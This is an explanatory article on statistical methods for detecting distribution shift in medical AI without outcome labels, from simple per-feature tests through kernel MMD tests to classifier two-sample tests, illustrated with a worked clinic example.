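# Statistical detection of distribution shift without outcome labels

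## What can a shift detector see without outcome labels?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to validate a predictive model and the data it receives in deployment. Developers estimate a model's accuracy on past cases separate from its training data, and the estimate carries over to new cases only if they come from the same distribution. In medicine they often do not, because populations age, hospitals replace scanners, epidemics come and go, and professional bodies rewrite diagnostic criteria. Statistical shift detection compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

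Comparing predictions with what happened to the patients would be simpler, but outcomes can take years to arrive. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women in a British screening programme had cancer, because the programme invites women only every three years and some tumours surface between visits or at the next one. A hospital that waited for such outcomes would learn of a failing model more than three years late. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that outcome labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare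 tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Label-free detection uses two datasets. The reference sample comes from a period or population in which the model was shown to work, so its outcomes ("labels") are on record. The deployment batch contains recent cases, such as last week's scans, with their inputs and the model's predictions but no outcomes.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the inputs of a case (an image, laboratory values, the patient's age) and y for its outcome. Their joint distribution factorises in two ways:

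p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of input is, and p(y|x) is how probable each outcome is for a given input. In the second factorisation, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(x|y) is how common each kind of input is among cases with a given outcome. An unlabelled batch provides direct information about p(x) and anything computed from x, including the model's predictions, but not about the other factors.

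Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed. The standard medical example is a new scanner. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial system on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme, with the same threshold for every machine. The system flagged 23.5% of the examinations from Siemens devices and 5.0% of those from Philips devices. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images, though the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers. The women differed from site to site, but the device is still the most likely cause of these gaps. The Philips scores were about ten points lower on a 100-point scale even after a regression adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, and radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers in the Philips group.

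Whether a new scanner causes covariate shift in the strict sense is arguable. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) lists differences between scanners among the common causes of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) treats them instead as a separate category, acquisition shift, in which the anatomy is the same but the device renders it differently. If a grey patch that indicated a tumour on the old machine is an artefact on the new one, p(y|x) has changed as well, and the definition of covariate shift no longer holds.

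Label shift, which medical writers call prevalence shift, is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same model marks 5% of patients as positive. If an epidemic caused the increase, more patients have pneumonia, but infected lungs look the same as before.

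Label shift also changes the probability that a patient with a given symptom has the disease. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough, and 10% of everybody else. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of 0.8%. When 5% have it, the probability is 30%. So label shift alters p(y|x) too, but it differs from the other kinds of shift because p(x|y) stays fixed. It also changes the distribution of inputs, since the share of patients who cough rises from 10.1% to 13.5%.

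Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), possibly with no change in the inputs. A new diagnostic criterion can cause it suddenly. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) counted sepsis cases in 198,494 hospital encounters under three established definitions. The definition most common in research gave 5,832 cases, and the one used for American hospital quality reporting gave 2,366. The study did not track a change over time, but if a hospital switched from the first definition to the second, its sepsis count would fall by more than half with no change in the inputs.

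Real changes often mix these kinds of shift, and the literature names them inconsistently, as Dombrowski and colleagues complain. Concept shift is also called "concept drift" or "annotation shift", and "data drift" can mean a change in the inputs alone or in the joint distribution.

### A clinic with two age groups

Suppose a clinic's model errs on 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones. During validation, 70% of the patients were younger, so the overall error rate was 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. Then a retirement home opens nearby and the mix moves to 50/50. The error rate within each group stays the same, but the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. A monitor that records patients' ages can detect the change in the age mix without seeing any diagnoses.

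If a university had opened instead and moved the mix to 90/10, the ages would have shifted by the same twenty percentage points, and the error rate would have fallen to 6%.

If the mix instead stays at 70/30 but a new diagnostic criterion takes effect, under which the model errs on 25% of older patients, the overall error rate rises to 11%. That is higher than after the retirement home opened, yet the distribution of ages and all other inputs is unchanged.

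Research on distribution shift tries to establish whether the data have changed, what kind of change it is, and whether it matters. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an experimental comparison of shift detectors, had similar goals but concentrated on detection because methods for the other two were still preliminary. Identifying the kind of change requires outside knowledge. A rise in coughing patients could come from a pneumonia epidemic, in which case a cough is now more likely to mean pneumonia, or from a week of bad air, in which case it is not. Lipton and colleagues point out that without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes, nobody can detect, measure and correct a shift from unlabelled data. It is even harder to tell from inputs whether a change matters, as the retirement home and university examples show.

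### The vocabulary of testing

To check whether anything has changed, statisticians use a two-sample test, which decides whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do, that is, p(x) = q(x), where q is the distribution behind the deployment batch. The analyst computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the samples diverge. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a significance level that the analyst fixed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues used 0.05, the customary choice.

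Suppose the clinic's detector counts the older patients in each batch of 20, and the reference sample is large enough to establish that their usual share is 30%. A batch should then contain about six. Chance alone puts ten or more in 4.8% of batches, so ten older patients give a p-value of 0.048. A detector at the 0.05 level therefore alarms at ten or more, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. If the true mix has become 50/50, it alarms on 59% of batches, which is its sensitivity, or power. Larger batches improve both rates: with 100 patients and an alarm at 39 or more, the false-alarm rate is 3.4% and the sensitivity is 99%. No batch size helps detect the new diagnostic criterion, because the detector alarms exactly as often as it would without the change.

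Large batches bring a trouble of their own. Suppose that 3,100 of 10,000 patients are older, where the reference share would predict 3,000. The p-value is about 0.015, so the detector alarms, but at a mix of 69/31 the error rate has gone from 8% to 8.1%. Is this a false alarm? Dolin and colleagues avoid the muddle by writing down two separate null hypotheses. One states that the distribution has not changed. The other states that performance has not fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

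M(reference) − M(deployment) ≤ τ

where M is a measure of performance such as accuracy. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm at 3,100 older patients is correct for the first hypothesis and false for the second. A false-alarm rate thus means little until one knows which event the detector is supposed to find: any shift, or a harmful shift, one that costs more performance than the tolerance allows. A direct test of the second hypothesis requires outcomes. So does the test for concept shift that Dolin and colleagues propose, which compares inputs and true labels jointly.

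A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misreading p-values is widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 such errors, several of which bear directly on monitoring. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that nothing changed. A large p-value does not show that the distribution is stable either, since at a 50/50 mix, 41% of the batches of 20 raise no alarm.

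A small p-value may also reflect a violated assumption other than the null hypothesis. The calculation for the clinic treats patients as independent draws, which would be wrong if a group from the retirement home came together one morning. Kelly and colleagues found that the women at their screening sites varied so much from week to week that real drift was hard to detect. Even when every assumption holds, a detector at the 0.05 level will raise false alarms on up to one in twenty stable batches, and these accumulate if it runs every day.

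### AUROC, for models and for detectors

Sensitivity and false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it (AUROC, or often just AUC) summarises a score's performance across all thresholds. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

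AUROC can evaluate either a diagnostic model or a shift detector, but the positives differ. For a diagnostic model, they are patients with the disease, as in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of the clinical use of ROC curves. For a detector, they are the shifted cases, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports AUROC in this way. A detector with a high AUROC can monitor a model with a low one, and neither value implies anything about the other.

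AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on how common the disease is, so it can be too reassuring. In the sepsis data of Dutta and colleagues, switching from the research definition to the quality-reporting definition raises the model's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 but lowers the share of true cases among its alerts.

Kelly and colleagues met the same problem in live screening when they ran their mammography system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold set on data from 2016. AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older data, so the system still ranked cases equally well. But in roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The old threshold no longer suited the new data. The team noticed this from the recall rate, which they could measure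 without knowing who had cancer, and adjusted the threshold.

### Batches and single inputs

A two-sample test checks a whole batch for shift. Other methods use the model to give each input an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which estimates how much that input differs from the reference data. Rabanser and colleagues note that shift detection becomes anomaly detection when the batch is a single example, and that their batch tests cannot determine whether a particular input is anomalous.

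In the clinic example, scoring batches detects the shift much better than scoring single patients. Since 30% of the reference patients were older, one older patient is only weak evidence of a shift. Scoring single patients by age group distinguishes patients of the 50/50 period from reference patients with an AUROC of only 0.60. Scoring batches of 20 by their number of older patients raises the AUROC to about 0.9. But larger batches take longer to fill, which is why *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) frames the problem partly as finding the smallest window of cases needed to detect a shift.

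Single-input scores are most useful for catching isolated abnormal inputs. One unreadable image among ten thousand barely changes the batch statistics, but it can still lead to a confident, wrong diagnosis. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call such cases hard failures, and call a model's gradual decline as its population changes a soft failure. However, the model does not necessarily misjudge an unusual input. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting errors and detecting inputs from another distribution as separate problems. The older patients in the clinic show why, since their data closely resemble the training data, yet the model gets 15% of them wrong.

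The two kinds of alarm also call for different responses. After an alarm on a single input, as Dombrowski and colleagues describe it, the hospital assumes that the model is still sound in general but unreliable for this case, which a clinician can then read without the model. An alarm on a batch puts the model in doubt, so the hospital has to re-evaluate it on current data before deciding whether to retrain it or take it out of service.

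## How do statistical tests compare two batches of inputs?

Counting older patients works in the clinic because only one yes-or-no feature has shifted. A hospital record has dozens of features, most of them continuous, and a scan has tens of thousands of pixels. The simplest way to compare two batches of such inputs is to test each feature separately.

### One feature at a time

For a continuous feature such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_ref(t) be the share of reference patients aged t or younger, and F_dep(t) the same share in the deployment batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

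D = max over t of |F_ref(t) − F_dep(t)|

If 70% of the reference patients are 65 or younger but only 50% of the batch, D is at least 0.2. For continuous features, the alarm threshold depends only on the sample sizes. When the reference sample is much larger than the batch, the threshold at the 0.05 level is about 1.36/√n, where n is the batch size. A gap of 0.2 therefore triggers an alarm in a batch of 100 (threshold 0.14) but not in a batch of 20 (threshold 0.30).

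The test is poor at detecting rare, extreme values. If a faulty laboratory analyser starts returning extremely high readings for 2% of patients, the two curves differ by at most 0.02, however high those readings are. A gap of that size reaches the threshold only in batches of at least about 4,600 patients.

For categories, such as sex or type of scanner, the chi-squared test compares the observed count O in each category with the count E that the reference shares predict:

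χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If the clinic expects 30 older patients in a batch of 100 and sees 39, χ² = 81/30 + 81/70 = 3.86, just above 3.84, the 0.05 threshold for two categories. The test also raises an alarm when the batch has 21 or fewer older patients.

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit scores, and many monitoring tools have adopted it. The analyst sorts the feature into bins and computes

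PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the reference sample in bin i and aᵢ is the share of the deployment batch. By custom, a value above 0.2 counts as a major shift. In the clinic this custom gives the wrong answer twice. When the retirement home moves the age mix from 70/30 to 50/50, PSI is 0.17, so there is no alarm, although the model now errs more often. When the university moves the mix to 90/10, PSI is 0.27 and the monitor alarms, although the model errs less often. The index depends on ratios, and a fall from 30% to 10% is a bigger ratio than a rise from 30% to 50%.

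The 0.2 threshold also doesn't change with batch size. For small changes, PSI is roughly χ² divided by the batch size n. With ten equally full bins and a batch of 50, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.2 in more than a third of stable batches. With a batch of 10,000 this practically never happens, but PSI also stays below 0.2 for some changes that a chi-squared test would easily detect.

### Many features, and the relations between them

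A monitor that tests 20 independent features at the 0.05 level will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of stable batches, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests runs at 0.0025. The probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-alarm probabilities, so the overall rate is at most 0.05 even if the features depend on each other.

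The correction makes each test less sensitive. In a batch of 100, the chi-squared test for age needs 44 older patients instead of 39 to raise an alarm, and its power against the 50/50 mix drops from 99% to 90%. For a scan with 50,000 pixels, each test would need a significance level of one in a million. Neighbouring pixels are also so similar that the correction is much stricter than it needs to be.

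Tests on single features can't detect a change that lies only in the relation between features, whatever correction is used. Suppose a software update misaligns two tables, so that each patient's record contains the next patient's blood results. Each column still holds the same values, so these tests raise alarms no more often than they would on stable data. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a benchmark of this kind, in which two ten-dimensional distributions differ only in the covariance of one pair of features. With 4,000 samples, the paper's best test, which compares whole records, detected the difference in 66% of trials.

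### Maximum mean discrepancy

The most common way to compare whole records is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, turned into a family of tests. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two records across all features. The kernel is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth γ determines how fast it falls.

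Averaging the kernel over a distribution p gives the mean embedding of p:

μ_p(t) = E[k(x, t)], with x drawn from p

This is the average similarity between a fixed point t and a random case from p. With a Gaussian kernel it behaves like a smoothed histogram, high where cases are common and low where they are rare. MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of the two distributions, in a space of functions that the kernel defines. The square of that distance works out to an expression in pairwise similarities:

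MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent reference cases, and y and y′ are independent deployment cases. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. If they differ, cases tend to be more similar to others from their own sample than to cases from the other sample.

With m reference cases and n deployment cases, the unbiased estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

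MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a case with itself, because that similarity is always 1 and would inflate the result. Over many samples, the estimates average to the true MMD². When the distributions are equal, the true value is zero, so individual estimates are often negative.

With a reference sample {0, 1}, a deployment batch {3, 4} and the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), the similarity within each sample is exp(−1) = 0.368. Across the samples, only 1 and 3 have noticeable similarity, at exp(−4) = 0.018, and the average over all four cross pairs is 0.0046. The estimate is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.0046, or about 0.73.

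### The permutation test

The analyst cannot tell from 0.73 alone whether the samples differ by more than chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses one table of thresholds for all continuous features, but the distribution of the MMD estimate under the null hypothesis depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Most analysts therefore use a permutation test. If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "deployment" are arbitrary, so the analyst pools the cases, then shuffles the labels and recomputes the estimate a few hundred times. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, whose estimate is at least as large as the observed one.

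With four points there are only three ways to form two pairs:

| Pairing | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} against {3, 4} (observed) | 0.73 |
| {0, 3} against {1, 4} | −0.38 |
| {0, 4} against {1, 3} | −0.35 |

The observed pairing has the largest estimate, so the p-value is 1/3. Two samples of two points can never give a smaller p-value, however far apart they are. The smallest possible p-value is 1/10 for samples of three and 1/35 for samples of four, so a test at the 0.05 level needs at least four points in each sample to raise an alarm.

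The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size, provided that the cases are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Patients who arrive as a group don't meet this condition.

The amount of computation grows with the square of the total number of cases. A reference sample of 10,000 and a batch of 1,000 give about 60 million pairs. The computer can calculate the similarities once and store them, but it has to add them up again for each permutation.

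### What the kernel guarantees, and what it leaves open

MMD cannot detect some differences with certain kernels. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, for which MMD is zero whenever two distributions have the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian or Laplace kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can then detect a shift in a mean, a variance, a correlation or any other aspect of the inputs, and its power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow.

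That guarantee does not extend to a batch of a given size, for which the estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth, γ. If γ is very small, each case resembles only itself, and all three averages are close to zero. If γ is very large, all cases look alike, and the averages are all close to one. Either way, the estimate is near zero whatever the data.

The usual choice is the median rule, which sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled sample. In the example with four points, the distances are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so γ = 2.5. The estimate then rises from 0.73 to 1.17, while the p-value stays at 1/3. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues call the rule a heuristic because no theory explains when it is a good choice (*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, 2014).

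### Why power falls in high dimensions

Reddi and colleagues argued that kernel tests do not cope with high-dimensional data as well as their reputation once suggested. That reputation came partly from a theorem that the error in estimating MMD² shrinks at the same rate, 1/√n, in any number of dimensions d. The theorem is true, but this rate does not help if MMD² itself shrinks as d grows.

The rest came from simulations that became easier with every added dimension. Gretton and colleagues compared two Gaussian distributions whose means differed in every coordinate, so each new coordinate supplied more evidence and the test's power hardly fell. In other experiments, the means differed in only one coordinate, and power fell fast as the number of dimensions grew. Reddi and colleagues consider the second design fairer because adding dimensions doesn't change the Kullback–Leibler divergence,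 which measures how much evidence an average case provides for telling two distributions apart.

For two Gaussians with variance σ² in each coordinate and means a distance δ apart, they derive the approximation

MMD² ≈ δ² / [γ² (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)]

The median rule gives γ ≈ σ√d, and the expression becomes δ² / [e σ² (d + 2)]. For a shift of one standard deviation, MMD² is then about 0.031 in 10 dimensions and 0.00037 in 1,000. The estimate's chance fluctuations shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d, so the shift becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the number of dimensions grows. Intuitively, the distance between two records adds up the differences in all coordinates, so a shift in one coordinate among a thousand hardly affects which records are close together.

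In this Gaussian case, the median rule is about the best choice, and with a much smaller bandwidth MMD² declines exponentially in d. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, MMD² declines exponentially even with the median rule, and a bandwidth proportional to d does better. Reddi and colleagues left a full proof to later work, but in their simulations of both cases, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

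A monitoring team can test a compact representation of the inputs instead of the raw values. Statisticians have also changed the test.

### Learned kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats all regions of the input space and all directions alike. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a kernel that contains a neural network φ:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The small constant ε ensures that the combined kernel is characteristic even if the network trains badly. Training maximises an estimate of MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies when the distributions differ. In large samples, this ratio determines the power of the test.

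Liu and colleagues train the network on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. If the network also trained on the test cases, it would learn chance differences between the two samples, and the observed labelling would look more extreme than the shuffled ones even without a shift.

One experiment tested the learned kernel on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect new test images in the same way. Image classifiers are markedly less accurate on the newer set. With 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, the learned kernel detected the difference in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was optimised with the same criterion. On particle-physics data with only four features and 3,000 samples, the rates were 40% and 38%, which is consistent with the learned kernel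 helping mainly with complex, high-dimensional inputs.

Every comparison requires its own training run, because the best kernel depends on the shift, which is not known in advance. The test phase must still compute all pairwise similarities and a new sum for each permutation. In the experiments, the whole procedure took about as long as training a classifier to separate the two samples. For a hospital with small batches, losing cases to training may matter more than the running time.

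### Combining several kernels

The MMDAgg test avoids splitting the data. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes it as running a test with each kernel in a collection and rejecting the null hypothesis if any test statistic exceeds its threshold. MMDAgg uses one set of resamples to find the threshold for each kernel and another to estimate how often at least one test would reject by chance. It then adjusts the thresholds until that rate matches the intended false-alarm rate. A Bonferroni correction would be too strict, because tests with similar bandwidths nearly always agree.

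Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, combine the kernels earlier, into one statistic that works like a soft maximum of the MMD values for each kernel, so one permutation test is enough. Neither MMDAgg nor MMD-FUSE trains a network, but both need many resamples. In a comparison of tests, *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses two sets of 1,999 resamples for MMDAgg and 1,999 permutations for MMD-FUSE.

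"MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test" reports that MMDAgg came close to the power of tests built on neural networks on image data. Using a wide range of bandwidths can thus recover much of the power lost by fixing one. But it only protects against a bad choice of bandwidth, and in simulations by Reddi and colleagues, even tests with the best bandwidth lost power as dimensions were added.

The choice of kernels still affects the test's power, especially for small batches. Terada, Ogio and colleagues (2025), in *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing*, used MMD-FUSE to compare heart patients who died with those who survived, in samples of 10 to 90 patients. Kernels that measure the overlap of quantum states gave more power than the usual Gaussian kernels when the test used all 12 clinical variables, but less on skewed synthetic data. A hospital that does not know how its data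 will shift cannot tell from such results which kernels to include.

### A test without permutations

Permutations are a burden for a monitor that must test many models or many subgroups. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, remove them by processing the data in order. They pair each reference case xᵢ with a deployment case yᵢ. Before looking at pair i, they use the earlier pairs to estimate where reference cases are more common than deployment cases:

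fᵢ(t) = (1/i) Σ_{j<i} [k(xⱼ, t) − k(yⱼ, t)]

The test then computes fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(yᵢ) for the new pair. If there has been a shift, this difference tends to be positive. If not, its expected value is zero regardless of the earlier pairs, so the running total is a martingale. In that case, the average difference divided by an estimate of its standard deviation approximately follows a standard normal distribution. At the 0.05 level, the test raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds 1.645.

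The amount of computation still grows with the square of n, but the test makes one pass over the pairs instead of hundreds. In simulations with 10 to 100 features, five of which had a shifted mean, the martingale test had slightly less power than the ordinary MMD test with 200 permutations. It consistently outperformed older tests that save time by skipping most of the pairs.

The proof covers only kernels that do not depend on the observed data, which excludes the median rule. Chatterjee and Ramdas still used the rule in their experiments, and the normal approximation still worked well. Pairing also requires samples of equal size, so a batch of 200 can be compared with only 200 cases from a reference sample of 10,000. The method does not restore the power that MMD loses in high dimensions, because it uses the same similarities.

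### Tests for narrow differences

MMD is good at finding broad, smooth differences. It can miss a narrow one, such as a faulty analyser that returns almost the same potassium value for one patient in twenty, because the kernel smooths the spike away. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, work with the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) instead, which expresses how many times more common an input is under one distribution than under the other. At a spike this ratio is far from 1, even if few cases are involved. An f-divergence averages a function f of the ratio:

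D_f = E[f(p(x)/q(x))], with x drawn from q

Different choices of f give different tests. Ribero and colleagues use kernels to estimate the ratio on one part of the data, compute the divergence on the other part, and set the threshold using permutations. They also test regularised divergences directly, including DrMMD, which amounts to MMD with a modified kernel that smooths less.

One benchmark comes from particle physics, where the reference distribution is a smoothly decaying energy spectrum and the alternative adds a narrow bump. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, the power of DrMMD rose to 96% as the bump grew. Ordinary MMD had little power against small bumps. But MMD was the most powerful test when the difference was a smooth ripple on a uniform distribution. A combination of all the divergences came second in the ripple test, so a team that does not know what kind of shift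 to expect loses little power by combining them.

These tests require a lot of computation. Calculating the likelihood ratio involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each case in one of the samples, and the work grows with the cube of the number of cases. For 1,000 cases, this takes on the order of a billion operations, compared with about a million similarities for MMD. Searching over bandwidths and regularisation strengths multiplies the work.

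More powerful tests also raise more alarms about differences that do not matter. Ribero and colleagues found this when studying machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. The accepted standard is a model retrained from scratch without those examples. But when they compared two such retrained models that differed only in a training setting, both MMD and DrMMD reported a difference in every trial. They solved the problem by changing the null hypothesis to test whether the model is closer to a retrained model than to the original one. The new test raised no alarms about proper retraining. Equivalence tests for data shift take a similar approach, in which the user specifies in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

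## Can a classifier that separates old data from new serve as a test?

If a classifier can tell last week's records from the reference records, the two samples must differ in some way. The idea is old, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analysed it for modern classifiers such as neural networks. The analyst labels every reference case 0 and every deployment case 1, shuffles the pooled cases and splits them in half. The analyst then trains a classifier, called the domain classifier, on one half to predict which sample a case comes from. The test statistic is its accuracy on the other half. The labels record only where a case came from, so the test needs no diagnoses.

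### From accuracy to a p-value

If the old and new samples are the same size and there is no shift, each held-out case is equally likely to be old or new, so no classifier can expect to get more than 50% right. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number right by chance. If the domain classifier gets 116 of 200 held-out cases right, or 58%, the one-sided p-value is about 0.014, and a detector using the 0.05 level raises an alarm. With the same accuracy on 100 cases, the p-value is about 0.067, and there is no alarm. At this level, an alarm requires at least 113 correct answers out of 200, or 59 out of 100.

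A permutation test can replace the binomial calculation. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) describe two versions in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*. The faster one keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the labels of the held-out cases. The other shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time, which may give a more sensitive threshold but multiplies the training time. As with MMD, both control the false-alarm rate at any sample size. They also prove that the power of either version approaches 100% as the samples grow, for any type of classifier, as long as its true accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed margin.

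Plain accuracy is misleading when the samples differ in size. With 10,000 reference cases and a batch of 200, a classifier that labels every case as reference is right 98% of the time. Averaging the accuracies for the two samples lowers its score to 50%, the same as random guessing. But *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) shows that this correction is not enough, because a classifier trained for overall accuracy may still label every case as reference. In the clinic near the retirement home, half of the new patients are older, compared with 30% of the reference patients. With these sample sizes, however, an older patient has only a 3% chance of coming from the new batch. Even the ideal classifier would therefore label everyone as reference, and the test would have no power. Lowering the cut-off for labelling a case as new from 50% to the batch's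 share of all cases, here 2%, solves the problem.

### What the accuracy measures

Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels as deployment. With equal samples, its true accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½ [q(A) − p(A)]

where q(A) is the share of deployment cases in A and p(A) the share of reference cases. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, use this identity to relate accuracy to other test statistics. It also leads directly to the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest value of q(A) − p(A) over all possible sets. The best achievable accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ TV. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

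If the clinic records only whether patients are older or younger, the retirement home's arrival produces a total variation distance of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 between the old and new data, and the best domain classifier is right 60% of the time. The university's arrival produces the same distance and accuracy, but it lowers the diagnostic model's error rate.

A trained classifier rarely achieves the best possible accuracy, so its true accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. A true accuracy of 58%, for example, means TV is at least 0.16. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) derives a figure of this kind from held-out accuracy and calls it the "classifier-detectable discrepancy". A low value may mean either that the data are stable or that the classifier is poor. The AUROC of the best domain classifier lies between ½ + ½ TV and ½ + TV, with TV on the scale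 from 0 to 1 used here, according to the bounds in Chen and Lei (2026), *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*.

Total variation takes in every difference between the distributions, whether or not anybody cares about it. The H-divergence, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the analyst choose which differences count. It is a general framework that includes MMD, as Kübler and colleagues note. The analyst picks a loss ℓ(x, a), the cost of having taken action a when the case turns out to be x. The lowest average loss that a single action can achieve is

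H(p) = min over a of E[ℓ(x, a)], with x drawn from p

One version of the divergence is

H((p + q)/2) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

where (p + q)/2 is an equal mix of old and new data. This is the extra loss from using one common action instead of the best action for each distribution. Suppose the action is to predict every patient's potassium level with a single number, and the loss is the squared error. Then H is the variance, and the divergence equals a quarter of the squared difference between the two means. It responds to a drift in the average potassium level and ignores a change in the spread. If the action is to choose a full probability model of the data and the loss is its log loss, the divergence responds to any difference. The loss depends only on the inputs, however, so the H-divergence can still raise alarms about benign shifts.

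### The cost of splitting the data

Suppose 100 patients arrive after the retirement home has opened, and the analyst compares them with 100 reference patients. Half of these 200 cases train the classifier, which leaves 100 for the test, about 50 from each sample. Even if the classifier learns the best rule, which is right 60% of the time, it reaches the required 59 correct answers in only about 62% of such comparisons. Counting the older patients in the whole batch, against a well-established reference share, detected the same shift 99% of the time. The classifier test is weaker because it tests only half of the batch and because chance variation among the held-out reference patients adds noise. A real classifier would also have to learn the rule from 100 training cases with dozens of features.

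Training the classifier on more of the cases improves it but leaves fewer for the test, which weakens it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the best split depends on the classifier, since a simple one needs less training data but misses complicated patterns. Kim and colleagues calculated the loss of power for normal distributions that differ only in their means, with many features and an equal split. Tests based on the accuracy of a linear classifier had a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, compared with the corresponding versions of Hotelling's test, a classical test for a difference in means, so they need nearly 1.8 times as many cases for the same power.

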